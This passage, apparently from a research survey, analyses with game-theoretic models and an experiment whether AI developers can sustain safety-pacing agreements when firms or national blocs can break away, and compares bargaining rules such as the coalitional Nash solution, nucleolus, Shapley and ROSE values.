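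Fudenberg and Koh prove a more general version for firms whose profits may follow different formulas, provided the hazard is low enough for racing to remain a credible response. Firms that start level can pace permanently if and only if, at every capability level they will pass through, each values joint pacing at least as much as joint racing. If one firm expects to do better in a race, the agreement fails, however much the other would gain from pacing.

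Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier, because the firms give up less growth by waiting for the threshold. A higher hazard also makes pacing easier, and so does greater patience if the hazard grows with distance above the threshold. But if the hazard rises in proportion to that distance, racing remains an equilibrium for some levels of risk even when safety progress raises the threshold almost as fast as the firms can advance.

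The timing of an agreement also matters, because firms already above the threshold have to pause until safety catches up and remain exposed to the hazard while they wait. With the values in the table and a hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms would rather race than pause if they were more than about 0.06 units above the threshold. Racing firms would cover that distance in about an eighth of the time it takes to add one unit of capability.

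The most profitable arrangement for the firms is not always the safest. Fudenberg and Koh show that if firms can base their behaviour on the whole history of the game, both can sometimes earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. Two firms might then keep their agreement and still expose everyone to danger.

So far, each firm could see its rival's capabilities immediately, but real AI companies often have more capable systems than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it, and assume that the rival sees the capability only when it is deployed. A firm that breaks the agreement can build a lead during the delay, and the rival can't take that lead away by racing later.

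With the same values and a hazard of 0.9, a firm that secretly starts racing gets 0.395 if its rival finds out after half a unit of time, just below the 0.400 it gets from pacing. If the rival takes a full unit to find out, the firm gets 0.410. Pacing is stable only if the delay is no longer than about 0.61 units. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for real companies, but in this example the threat of a race deters a firm only if its rival would find out soon enough. In the lowest region of effective hazard, pacing fails whatever the delay. If the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)α, pacing can be stable whatever the delay, because a firm wouldn't want to race even if its rival never noticed. Between these regions, outside checks on unreleased models could make pacing possible where it would otherwise fail.

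The model has only two firms, so it can't show what happens when a group leaves. With three firms, pacing could be better than racing for each firm and still fail because two of them could do even better with a joint plan of their own.

### An experiment with pairs of players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports how people behaved when they played such a race for money. The researchers recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played a technology company with one competitor. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps.

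Unsafe development also paid more in each round. Two safe players earned 1 unit each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

The winner could also lose everything in a setback. The chance of this was a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe. If the maximum was 60%, for example, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

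The researchers predicted that people would choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In the main analysis, players chose unsafe development about 56% of the time in both groups. The figure was 64% in the 10% group, which the researchers added later.

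The clearest pattern was that players' odds of choosing unsafe development were roughly twice as high if their rival had chosen it in the previous round. Players who started with an unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later. These findings come from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers caution doesn't establish cause and effect.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had been safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind was associated with about a third higher odds of an unsafe choice. That estimate was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first choice. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimated effect was reversed, with those who were ahead somewhat more likely to make another.

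If players can only be always safe or always unsafe, mutual safety is an equilibrium once the maximum risk reaches about 51.5%. At that level, the risk of a setback reduces an unsafe player's expected payoff against a safe rival from 121.6 units to 59, which equals each player's expected payoff when both are safe.

The result changes when players can react to each other. A player can be unsafe once and then copy the rival's previous choice. Against a rival who is always safe, this gives a lead of half a step, which is enough to win. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, the chance of a setback is only 10%, and the expected payoff is about 99 units instead of 59. Always playing safe was therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 90%, the only equilibrium among the four strategies the researchers considered was to start safe and then copy the rival. At 10% and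 60%, the equilibrium strategies led to unsafe play.

Restraint that depends on what the rival does thus held up better than unconditional restraint, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the experiment's risk levels don't carry over to an agreement to prevent a shared catastrophe. In the experiment, only a winner, or players who tied, could suffer a setback, so falling behind protected a player from it. A real catastrophe would also harm the developers that had held back.

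## When several developers gain by leaving together

A developer that free rides on a safety agreement gains only if the others keep holding back. Several developers that leave together can gain even if nobody else holds back, because they can pool their computing power, staff or research and advance faster than those that remain.

### A research race among three equal firms

The research race in Vohra and Ray, in which three identical firms compete for a prize worth 1, shows how this can break up an agreement. The prize goes to whoever makes a breakthrough first. Each firm or group chooses a research rate, which determines how likely it is to make the breakthrough at any moment. If the firms are patient, so that they hardly mind when the prize arrives, a group's chance of winning is its share of the total research rate. In Vohra and Ray's formula, a group of s firms with research rate λ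 pays

λ² / (2sᵃ),

where a is the synergy parameter, which measures how much the firms gain by pooling. If a is 4, a pair pays a sixteenth of what a single firm would pay for the same research rate.

Suppose firms 1 and 2 work together against firm 3, and each side chooses the rate that is best for it given the other's. The pair's rate is 1.6 and firm 3's is 0.4, so the pair wins 80% of the time. Each side spends 0.08 on research, which leaves 0.72 for the pair and 0.12 for firm 3. If all three firms race separately, each wins a third of the time and has 0.22 left after its costs. If all three work together, they have no rival to beat and can do their research cheaply, which leaves almost the whole prize to share.

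| Arrangement | Payoffs | Total research rate |
|---|---|---|
| All three separate | 0.22 each | 1.41 |
| A pair against one firm | 0.36 for each partner, 0.12 for the other firm | 2.00 |
| All three together | About 1 to share | 0.93 |

The last rate applies when the firms discount the future by 1% per unit of time. It falls towards zero as the firms become more patient.

If three firms split the prize equally, each gets 0.33. A firm that left alone would get only 0.12, because the other two would stay together. But any two firms can get 0.36 each by leaving together, so they block the equal split.

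No division passes the ordinary test, but some pass Vohra and Ray's test, which assumes that a departing pair shares its 0.72 equally. Two firms then leave only if both have less than 0.36, so at least two of the three must get 0.36 or more. Of the divisions that meet this condition, (0.36, 0.36, 0.28) has the largest Nash product. The third firm is no different from the other two, but it accepts 0.28 because it would get 0.12 if they left.

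A pair can block the equal split once the synergy parameter is above about 3.3. At that level, the pair spends about a tenth of what a single firm would spend for the same research rate. Stronger synergy leaves the third firm worse off. At a parameter of 6, each partner in a breakaway pair gets 0.42, so a consortium that stays together can give the third firm at most 0.16.

The formula seems to treat λ²/(2sᵃ) as the whole group's cost by mistake, because Vohra and Ray's description of how the firms combine their budgets makes it the cost to each member. Counting every member's cost would raise the threshold to about 4.3, and the payoffs in the table would then correspond to a parameter of 5, but the argument would not change.

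Either way, a pair will break away only if pooling saves a great deal of money. Pooling AI development may save that much. Public AI's *Airbus for AI*, a proposal for countries to build AI jointly, argues that scale favours the largest players at every stage, from data and computing power to deployment. But companies that each already have enough computing power for their largest projects might save much less.

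If the prize is a powerful AI system, the average wait for it is 0.71 units of time when the firms race separately, 0.50 when two of them pool, and about 1.08 with the full consortium. A side deal can be worse for safety than no deal because it shortens the wait.

A consortium doesn't always slow research down, however. In *Research Joint Ventures* (2022), which models three firms that need outside finance, a joint venture of all three makes innovation more likely if competition between them isn't too intense. A consortium meant to pace research would therefore need an explicit limit on speed.

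### When the firms have different costs

The firms in the race are equally strong, but in Vohra and Ray's cartel example, firms can have different costs. The full cartel holds when costs are equal because one firm's departure would make the other two split up. If costs are unequal, the other two may have a reason to stay together.

Suppose the price is 23 minus the total number of units sold, and three firms have costs per unit of 1, 3 and 5. When two of them pair up, the one with lower costs produces everything the pair sells and pays the other to stop producing. This saves money, so the pair can be worth keeping even though the third firm sells more as a result.

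| Firm that leaves | Its profit if the other two stay together | The other two's profit together | The other two's profit if they split up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 (cost 1) | 64 | 36 | 34 |
| Firm 2 (cost 3) | 36 | 64 | 58 |
| Firm 3 (cost 5) | 21.78 | 75.11 | 74 |

In each case, the remaining pair earns more by staying together, so a firm that leaves can count on the profit in the second column. Those profits add up to 121.78, but the full cartel earns only 121, so it can't give all three firms enough to stay.

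The shortfall is less than 1%, and the result is sensitive to the firms' costs. If the costs were 3 − d, 3 and 3 + d, the full cartel would fail only for values of d between about 1.67 and 2.06. At least one of the remaining pairs would split up if the differences were smaller. If they were larger, moving all production to the cheapest firm would save the full cartel enough to satisfy everyone. Unequal strength therefore doesn't always break an agreement. In another example from Vohra and Ray, with a demand parameter of 10 and costs of 2, 3 and 4, the firms could claim 9, 4 and 1.78 by leaving, but the cartel holds because it earns 16, which gives them 9, 4 and 3.

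### Leaders and laggards

The research race can also include a leader. Suppose one firm pays a sixteenth of what each of the other two pays for the same research rate. If all three race separately, the leader gets 0.62 and each laggard gets 0.08. If the laggards pool their research with a synergy parameter of 4, they match the leader's costs. The leader then gets 0.375 and each laggard gets about 0.19.

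The leader would reject an equal split, because it can get more than a third of the prize alone even if the laggards pool. But a division of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), with the leader's share first, passes the ordinary test. It gives the leader and one laggard 0.8 together, more than the 0.72 they can make against the other laggard. It gives the two laggards 0.4, more than the 0.375 they can make together. Three equal firms have no such division, because any two of them can make 0.72.

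These figures assume that the leader gains nothing from a laggard's research. If the leader and a laggard could make more than about 0.81 together, no division would pass the ordinary test.

Firms can also use the threat of pooling against a rival that has more bargaining power but no technical lead. In the example with three equal firms, suppose that firm 1 has twice the bargaining weight of each of the others. Without any threat from pairs, it would get half of the prize. But firms 2 and 3 could leave and take 0.36 each. Under Vohra and Ray's test, the firms could settle on (0.40, 0.36, 0.24), which reduces firm 1's share by a fifth. Vohra and Ray show in their supplementary notes that the three-firm consortium can also survive with unequal bargaining weights.

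Pooling among laggards is probably less dangerous than pooling that includes the leader. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk of disaster depends only on the most capable firm, so a laggard adds no risk until it catches up. Under one of their equilibrium strategies, the laggard races at full speed while the leader waits for it. The leader waits only if safety is not too far behind; otherwise it prefers to keep its lead and accept the risk.

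An agreement could try to keep the leaders in by giving them more control. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the two strongest parties, the United States and China, the only initial seats on its executive council, whose members would pay for the regular budget. The council's proactive decisions require consensus, so either country could veto them, but other countries would have less say in the terms they had to follow.

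### Blocs formed by country or shared values

Developers in the same country can more easily make a binding side deal, because one government can enforce it. To see how national blocs might affect an agreement, suppose four equal, patient firms compete for the prize, two in country A and two in country B, again with a synergy parameter of 4. Firms can pool research only within their own country unless all four reach an agreement.

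| Arrangement | Each firm in A | Each firm in B | Total research rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four separate | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.73 |
| Only A's firms pool | 0.31 | 0.08 | 2.49 |
| Both countries' firms pool | 0.19 | 0.19 | 4.00 |
| All four agree and share equally | About 0.25 | About 0.25 | Low if the firms are patient |

A's two firms would leave the full agreement if they expected B's firms to remain separate, because each would get 0.31. They would stay if they expected B's firms to pool in response, because each would then get only 0.19. B's firms would prefer to pool, since pooling raises their payoffs from 0.08 to 0.19. The full agreement can therefore hold if each country expects the other to respond by forming its own bloc.

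If the agreement breaks down anyway, two competing blocs have more than twice the total research rate of four separate firms, but each firm gains only 0.03 from forming blocs.

The barrier between the countries also protects the equal split. Without the barrier, three of the four firms could leave together and make 0.855, or 0.285 each. Vohra and Ray expect the main threats in larger races to come from bare majorities like this one.

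Real barriers are less absolute, and a member of one bloc might leave to join a member of another. Vohra and Ray's main method doesn't allow this. In their supplementary notes, they explain that such a departure threatens a bloc only if the other bloc hasn't given the potential partner enough to stay. The amount one bloc must give its members then depends on how much the other gives, and Vohra and Ray only sketch ways to solve this problem.

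Shared values could also hold a bloc together. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, discusses an AI developer run by a partnership of democratic states. Member states would have guaranteed access to the developer's models and some influence over how it trained and controlled them. The partnership might care more about trustworthiness or democratic legitimacy than competing companies do, but AMC Insights cautions that it would not favour safety by default. A bloc united by democratic values could still race against developers outside it.

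Some proposals begin with a bloc and try to widen it later. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) suggests that the United States and its allies could train the most advanced models in a joint project. The project would start with a pilot, absorb the remaining projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Access to advanced chips would give countries and companies a reason to join. Outsiders could hardly match such a large group in the race, so its members would have less to gain from a wider agreement once they were ahead.

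### When cooperation between labs raises the risk

The races above leave out the danger of a catastrophe. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) studies pairs of labs that pool resources when a catastrophe is possible. Its model builds on the two-player race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

In that race, the value of each lab's technology changes randomly over time, and each lab decides when to deploy it. The first to deploy pays a fixed cost and takes the larger share of the value. Longer safety research makes a safe deployment more likely. An unsafe deployment causes a catastrophe that harms both labs.

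Suppose that deployment costs 10, the leader's share is 80%, deployment is safe 80% of the time, and a catastrophe costs each lab 100. With a technology worth V, the expected payoffs are

- 0.64V − 30 for the lab that deploys first
- 0.16V − 20 for the lab that comes second.

Both payoffs include an expected loss of 20 from catastrophe, so it doesn't affect which position a lab prefers. Each lab wants to be first once V is above about 20.8, but the leader's expected payoff is positive only when V is above about 46.9. Between these values, in the range Kapelko calls the Suicide Region, labs race even though they expect to lose by racing.

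Now suppose that two labs with technologies worth 15 each share computing power, data and some research results, which raises the value of each technology by half, to 22.5. Neither lab wanted to deploy first before the deal, but now deploying first gives an expected payoff of −15.6 and coming second gives −16.4. Both labs therefore race, and both end up worse off than they were before the deal.

Kapelko argues that pooling brings deployment forward and leaves less time for safety research. Cooperation therefore increases total expected damage unless the labs have to pay for the added risk. The proposed fee equals the added expected damage. For example, if a deal brings deployment forward by half a year, a year of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe by 4 percentage points, and a catastrophe would cause damage of 1,000, the fee would be 20. Kapelko's formula may set the fee too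 high because it uses the two labs' combined gain to calculate the time saved. For two equal labs, this doubles the calculated time saved.

A matchmaker would find partners, handle the legal work and check that both sides kept the deal. It would collect the fee and spend it on alignment research. Labs would take part voluntarily, because arranging such deals themselves would cost more. Kapelko expects the gains from cooperation to be much larger than any reasonable fee. But the fee rises in proportion to the damage, so it could exceed those gains if the catastrophe were bad enough. The labs might then not cooperate, which would avoid the added risk, or pool without the matchmaker if that were cheap.

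The plan also depends on which research the fund pays for. If too much of that research speeds up AI capabilities as well, the fund can't make AI safe before the leading lab deploys, however many deals the matchmaker arranges. In a stricter version of the model, if any of the research speeds up capabilities, arranging more deals eventually makes things worse.

Kapelko doubts that a matchmaker could pair American and Chinese programmes, because export controls and investment reviews already obstruct such deals. It would mostly pair labs within a bloc, and a government might press even those labs to bypass it. The model also assumes that a deal between two labs doesn't reduce the value of anyone else's technology. It therefore omits the competitive loss to the labs left out, though it includes the danger that pooling creates for everyone. Vohra and Ray's race includes that loss but omits the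 danger.

### Pooling in practice

Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, reports that xAI is renting out computing power to Anthropic, and argues that companies close to the frontier see no business case in being second-best. The rental resembles a laggard joining the leader. In the research race, a leader that only paid one laggard to stop would raise their combined payoff from 0.70 to 0.72, so the attraction of a real deal is more likely to be the resources the laggard can supply.

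Other ties are looser. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘The Fix Is In’ in AI. Musk, Nvidia, OpenAI & AI Agents* that OpenAI brought its models to Google's cloud in October 2026. This gives OpenAI another way to sell its models but doesn't combine the companies' research. Parekh also reports that Tesla and SpaceX had formed committees to discuss a merger. Elon Musk runs both, so their merger might change the balance between rivals less than a merger of independent developers would. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a financial crash could let dominant firms absorb their competitors unless regulators act first.

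Outside the United States and China, pooling is mainly an attempt to catch up. *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) connects the Canadian developer Cohere's expansion in Europe with a wider effort to build alternatives to American and Chinese technology. In February 2026, the European Commission launched a competition that will fund one project to train a frontier model (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Canada is joining Europe's shared supercomputer network, which EuroHPC JU runs, according to TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026).

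Sources disagree about how far such a group could get. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) argues that European and other "bridge powers" could probably pool enough computing power to produce frontier models within a few years, though they would need to invest much more to keep up. It also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. According to AMC Insights, computing power and energy have been much harder to pool than talent because training a frontier model has required huge numbers of chips in one place.

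The gap in spending is also very large. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites an estimate that private AI investment in the United States reached nearly $286 billion in 2025. It projects that five American technology companies will spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, and concludes that no coalition of middle powers could come close to these levels.

None of these groups formed by leaving a safety agreement, so they are evidence that developers and countries can pool resources, but not that they would break an agreement to do so. Judging by the spending figures, a group of only middle powers that broke away would probably not overtake the American leaders. Two leading companies that pooled their computing power and research would threaten an agreement more, because they would start at the frontier.

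## Choosing a division that no group can improve on

If some developers would leave the Nash solution, the developers can keep the same options but change the rule for dividing the gains. The smallest change, called the coalitional Nash solution, is to discard every division that some group would block and then choose the remaining division with the largest product of gains.

In the close-pair example, developers 1 and 2 can make 0.8 on their own, so developer 3 can get at most 0.2. Within that limit, the product of gains is largest at (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The two rules give the same answer whenever the Nash solution is stable.

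In *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution*, Compte and Jehiel (2010) derived this rule from a model of negotiation. In each period, a randomly chosen player proposes a deal. Only one team can form, and the team of all the players produces the largest surplus. If there is an efficient equilibrium in which players don't change their strategies over time, its payoffs approach the coalitional Nash solution as the players become more patient. But such an equilibrium may not exist even when the core is non-empty. The players may then waste part of the surplus, for instance by forming a smaller team, even though a stable division among all of them was available.

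### Why group threats act as limits

Vohra and Ray derive the same rule from axioms. Three of them adapt Nash's axioms of efficiency, independence of scale and independence of irrelevant alternatives to games in which groups can leave. If a party's scores are restated in other units, the threats must be too, and removing options that the parties did not choose must leave the threats unchanged. A fourth axiom requires that if the rule chooses a division throughout a series of games that get closer and closer to some other game, that division is also among its choices in that game.

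The fifth axiom, the expansion axiom, is new. Suppose only two divisions are possible, no group blocks either, and the rule accepts both. Now multiply each party's payoffs in both divisions by a factor above 1, which can differ between parties, and leave the threats unchanged. The axiom requires that, for each division, some choice of factors keeps the enlarged division acceptable.

Because the units are arbitrary, enlarging the payoffs has the same effect as shrinking the threats. The axiom therefore implies that there is always some way to shrink the threats so that a chosen division stays chosen. Vohra and Ray's proof repeats this until no threats are left. The rule must then choose the same division in a game without threats, where the other axioms require it to compare divisions by the product of gains. So the rule chooses among the unblocked divisions by the product of gains alone.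 The five axioms allow some parties to have more bargaining weight than others, and adding a symmetry axiom makes the weights equal.

An example shows what the expansion axiom excludes. Three parties get 0 each without a deal, and the only full agreements are (3, 3, 1) and (2, 2, 4). Parties 1 and 2 could leave together, but one of them would get 6 and the other nothing, so they block neither agreement. Vohra and Ray construct a rival rule that still values this threat at 1 each for parties 1 and 2, and subtracts those amounts from their payoffs before multiplying. The products are 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 and 1 × 1 × 4 = 4, so the agreements tie.

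If we double all the payoffs in both agreements but leave the threat unchanged, the products become 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 and 3 × 3 × 8 = 72. The rival rule now rejects the first agreement, and it would do the same if we multiplied the payoffs by any other factor above 1, so it violates the axiom. The coalitional Nash solution subtracts nothing for the threat and chooses (2, 2, 4) even before the doubling, because that agreement's product is 16 and the other's is 9.

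Vohra and Ray consider the expansion axiom natural and weak but leave readers to judge it. Accepting the axiom comes close to assuming the conclusion. Someone who thinks that a group's alternatives should always earn it something would probably reject the axiom, because on that view a weaker threat should move the deal in the other parties' favour, as it does under the rival rule.

A more direct argument for treating group threats as limits is that others have no reason to believe a threat that the group would lose by carrying out. If developers 1 and 2 could make only 0.5 on their own, for example, they would lose by leaving an equal split that gives them 0.67. Vohra and Ray quote Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton, who made this argument in 1989 about the outside options of individuals.

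Disagreement payoffs work differently because the rule measures every gain from them. Raising one party's disagreement payoff usually changes the solution, even if that party was already getting much more than the new payoff. Vohra and Ray attribute this to independence of scale, which also lets the zero point of a party's scores move. They therefore doubt that subtracting disagreement payoffs expresses any principle of fairness.

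### Credible threats

So far, a group could threaten to leave and divide its gains however it liked. Under Vohra and Ray's own test, the group must divide them by the same rule as everyone else. It can therefore threaten only to adopt its own coalitional Nash solution, which must also survive threats from smaller groups within the departing group.

Vohra and Ray prove that when each group's feasible set is convex, it is enough to check a division against each group's ordinary Nash solution, ignoring the threats within the group. This removes the need to work upwards from the smallest groups. With transferable payoffs and equal bargaining weights, the ordinary Nash solution is an equal split, so a division passes if every group has at least one member who already gets an equal share of what the group could make.

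When every pair can make 0.8, at least two of the three developers must therefore get 0.4. The solution is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), in any order, even though the core is empty.

Credible threats also change the answer to the original close-pair example. Only one of developers 1 and 2 now needs 0.4, so the solution is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). Under the ordinary test, the pair would leave either division because together they get only 0.7.

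Vohra and Ray show that, with transferable payoffs and equal weights, their solution is as equal as credible threats allow. If we add up the payoffs of the poorest party, the poorest two and so on, no other division that passes the test does at least as well on every total and better on at least one. They call this "pragmatic egalitarianism" because the parties move towards equality until some group would leave.

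They also prove that a full agreement can pass the credible-threat test under fairly mild conditions. Payoffs must be transferable, parties must keep the same relative bargaining weights in every group, and all the parties together must be able to make at least as much as they could in separate groups.

For equal weights, the proof constructs a suitable division by finding the group that can make the most per member and giving each member that amount. It repeats this with the remaining parties until everyone has a payoff, then shares out whatever is left. When every pair of developers can make 0.8, two developers get 0.4 each, and the remaining 0.2 can go to the third.

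No group can then offer all its members more. When the first of its members received a payoff, the whole group was still available, so its average can't have been higher than the average that member received.

Vohra and Ray's theorem, as stated, compares the full group only with pairs of separate groups, but the proof needs to compare it with any number of separate groups. Suppose ten developers are divided into five pairs, each pair can make 1, all ten together can make 2, and no other group can make anything. Any two separate groups make at most 2, so the stated condition holds. But a pair can improve on a full agreement unless at least one of its members gets 0.5 or more. Satisfying all five pairs would take at least 2.5, and the full group makes only 2, so some pair can improve on any full agreement.

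The theorem doesn't extend to all cases without payments. In the roommate example, each pair has only one possible outcome, so having to follow a common rule doesn't weaken the pair's threat, and some pair blocks every full agreement. The theorem also assumes that what a group can make doesn't depend on how the others organise themselves. The pollution example violates this assumption, and full cooperation fails there even with payments and credible threats. Most agreements between AI developers would violate it too, so one has to check them case by case.

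### Treating two identical developers differently

In Treutlein's three-developer example, which has no side payments, the Nash solution gives developers 1 and 2 about 4.33 each, but they can secure 5 each as a pair.

Suppose first that the pair can threaten any split. Developer 3 can get more than 3 only if developer 1 or 2 puts some effort into option 3. The pair could then both do better by leaving and moving that effort to option 2. Every stable division therefore gives developer 3 exactly 3, which is what it would get without a deal. Its gain is zero, so the product of gains is zero for every stable division, and (5, 5, 3) ties with lopsided divisions such as (5.4, 3, 3). An obvious tie-break is to leave developer 3 out of the product, which selects (5, 5, 3).

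With credible threats, the pair can threaten only its own Nash solution of 5 each. One of the two must then get at least 5, but the other can get less. Suppose developer 1 gets 5 and, starting from (5, 5, 3), developer 2 moves a share t of its effort from option 2 to option 3. Developers 1 and 2 each lose 0.5t, and developer 3 gains 2t. To stay at 5, developer 1 moves the same share of its own effort from option 2 to option 1. It regains its 0.5t, but developer 2 loses another 2.5t.

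The payoffs are then 5, 5 − 3t and 3 + 2t, and the product of gains is 2 × (2 − 3t) × 2t. This is largest when t is 1/3, so the solution is (5, 4, 3.67). Swapping the first two players' roles gives another solution, (4, 5, 3.67).

Developers 1 and 2 have the same abilities and bargaining weight, yet one gains twice as much as the other. Vohra and Ray's symmetry axiom doesn't forbid this, because it covers only games without group threats. Their rule is still impartial in that it allows either developer to be the one who gains more, but the developers have to choose between the two divisions, and each would get 1 more from the division that favors it.

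Tossing a coin doesn't solve the problem. Before the toss, developers 1 and 2 would each expect 4.5, so both would rather leave and take 5. After the toss, the winner has no reason to leave, so the coin would work only if neither could leave beforehand. Taking turns also fails, because the pair could leave and get 5 each in every round.

It is also doubtful that developer 2 would accept a payoff of 4. Developer 2 could propose leaving with developer 1 on terms that give developer 1 a payoff of 5.1 and itself 4.5. Developer 1 would put a fifth of its effort into option 1 and the rest into option 2, while developer 2 would put all of its effort into option 2. The assumption of credible threats rules this offer out, because under it the pair would have to split its gains equally. The assumption might be realistic if a strong custom or a legal rule required equal terms. Companies that can negotiate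 any terms would probably find the offer, so (5, 5, 3) is the safer choice for them.

Developer 3 gains nothing from (5, 5, 3) and has no reason to sign. This does no harm in this example, since developer 3 chooses option 1 with or without a deal. But if a safety agreement needed developer 3 to slow down, that restraint would be worth something to the others, so there might be stable divisions that reward developer 3 for it.

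### Changing the disagreement point

Treutlein suggests keeping the Nash solution but calculating it from a different disagreement point, namely what each party could secure alone against the worst efficient responses. This fails both in the example where developers 1 and 2 share an aim that hurts developer 3 and in the three-developer example above.

The table shows both calculations, starting with the three-developer example. In both, the smallest efficient contributions from other developers are zero, so each developer's disagreement payoff is the most it can produce for itself. As before, q is the share of their effort that developers 1 and 2 put into option 3, and the rest goes into option 2.

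| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested disagreement point | (3, 3, 3) | (5, 5, 5) |
| Payoffs | 5 − q, 5 − q, 3 + 4q | 8 − 2q, 8 − 2q, 5 + 12q |
| Product of gains | (2 − q)² × 4q | (3 − 2q)² × 12q |
| Value of q with the largest product | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Nash solution | (4.33, 4.33, 5.67) | (7, 7, 11) |
| What developers 1 and 2 can secure as a pair | 5 each | 8 each |

Developers 1 and 2 block the Nash solution in both examples. In the first, the suggested point is the same as the original one. The suggestion fails because it is based only on what each developer can secure alone, not on what two can secure together.

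The coalitional Nash solution does better in the second example, again starting from (5, 5, 5). Suppose developer 1 moves a share s of its effort from option 2 to option 1, while developer 2 stays with option 2. The payoffs become 8 + s, 8 − 4s and 5 + 5s. Developers 1 and 2 can't both get more by acting as a pair, so this division is stable even if they can threaten any split. The product of gains is largest when s is about 0.40, which gives about (8.40, 6.42, 6.98). With credible threats, the solution is (8, 6.5, 8.3). Developers 1 and 2 can swap places in either solution.

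Developer 3 gains in both versions, but it gains nothing from the even-handed division (8, 8, 5). The rule can therefore favour one of two identical developers even when groups are allowed to threaten any split.

### The nucleolus and the Shapley value

Two older rules are available when payoffs are transferable. One of them, the nucleolus, is based on each group's incentive to leave, which is what its members could make on their own minus what they get from the division. The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest of these differences as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on.

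If a stable division exists, the nucleolus is stable, according to *A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games* (2025). A stable division leaves no group with a positive difference, so neither does the division with the smallest maximum difference. If the core is empty, the nucleolus minimizes the largest gain any group could make by leaving, according to *Path coalitional games* (2011). When every pair can make 0.8, the nucleolus is the equal split, and each pair could gain 0.13 by leaving.

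In the close-pair example, the nucleolus is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The pair gets 0.1 more than the 0.8 it could make alone, and developer 3 gets 0.1 when it could make nothing alone. The coalitional Nash solution of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) gives developer 3 more but leaves the pair no margin. If the pair could actually make 0.85 alone, it would leave that division but not the nucleolus. AI developers can only guess what a breakaway group could achieve, so the margin may be worth having.

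The nucleolus also depends on threats that nobody would carry out. If the pair could make only 0.6, the equal split would be stable, but the nucleolus would still be (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

The Shapley value gives each party the average amount it adds to what the group can make, taken over all the orders in which the parties could join one at a time. In the close-pair example, developer 3 adds 0.2 if it joins last and nothing otherwise, so it gets about 0.07 and the others get about 0.47 each.

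This division is stable, but the Shapley value can be unstable even when stable divisions exist, as *The Complexity of Matching Games* (2022) points out. The Shapley value is always stable in convex games, where a party adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller group inside it. According to *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (2026), every joining order in a convex game produces a division in the core. The Shapley value is the average of these divisions, and an average of stable divisions is stable.

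The three-developer example becomes a convex game if payments are possible. Developer 3 then adds nothing if it joins first, 1 if it joins second and 2 if it joins last, for an average of 1. The Shapley value and the nucleolus are both (5.5, 5.5, 4), compared with (5, 5, 5) for the Nash solution. Both divisions are stable.

Game theorists have extended the Shapley value to parties that can't pay one another, and Treutlein lists several of these extensions for future study. One of them, due to Shapley, uses weights to put the parties' payoffs on a common scale, then calculates the value as if the parties could transfer payoffs to one another. The result is a solution if the parties can reach it without transfers.

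In the three-developer example with weights of 2, 2 and 1, developers 1 and 2 can together make a weighted gain of 8, and adding developer 3 doesn't increase it. Developer 3 therefore gets no gain, the others get a weighted gain of 4 each, and the solution is (5, 5, 3). This division happens to be stable, but the extension can't guarantee stability because it gives the ordinary Shapley value when payments are possible.

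### The ROSE value

Treutlein also mentions the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value, a 2022 proposal intended to make threats less profitable. In its basic form, the parties can pay one another.

With two parties, one gets the initiative at random. That party chooses an action and pays the other just enough to respond in the way that is best for both. The other party can then offer a better joint plan, guarantee the first party the same payoff, and keep the rest. Each party's ROSE value is its average payoff over the two orders. With more parties, the calculation similarly averages over every possible order.

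If a company acquires a way to damage its rival by a fixed amount, whatever the rival does, the company's ROSE value doesn't change, though its position under Nash's threat point could improve. The company can still benefit under ROSE from threatening to punish only certain choices by the rival.

Every party's ROSE value is at least what it could guarantee itself alone, but a group's members may together get less than the group could guarantee itself. Suppose developer 1 has time for one safety audit, which it can do at no loss to itself and which is worth 1 to whichever of developers 2 and 3 receives it. Developer 1 and either of the others can together produce a total value of 1, and all three together can also produce only 1.

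| Rule | Developers 1, 2, 3 | Would a pair leave if it could split its gains freely? |
|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Yes |
| Coalitional Nash solution, any threats | 1, 0, 0 | No |
| Coalitional Nash solution, credible threats | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | Yes |
| Nucleolus | 1, 0, 0 | No |
| Shapley value | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | Yes |
| ROSE value | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | Yes |

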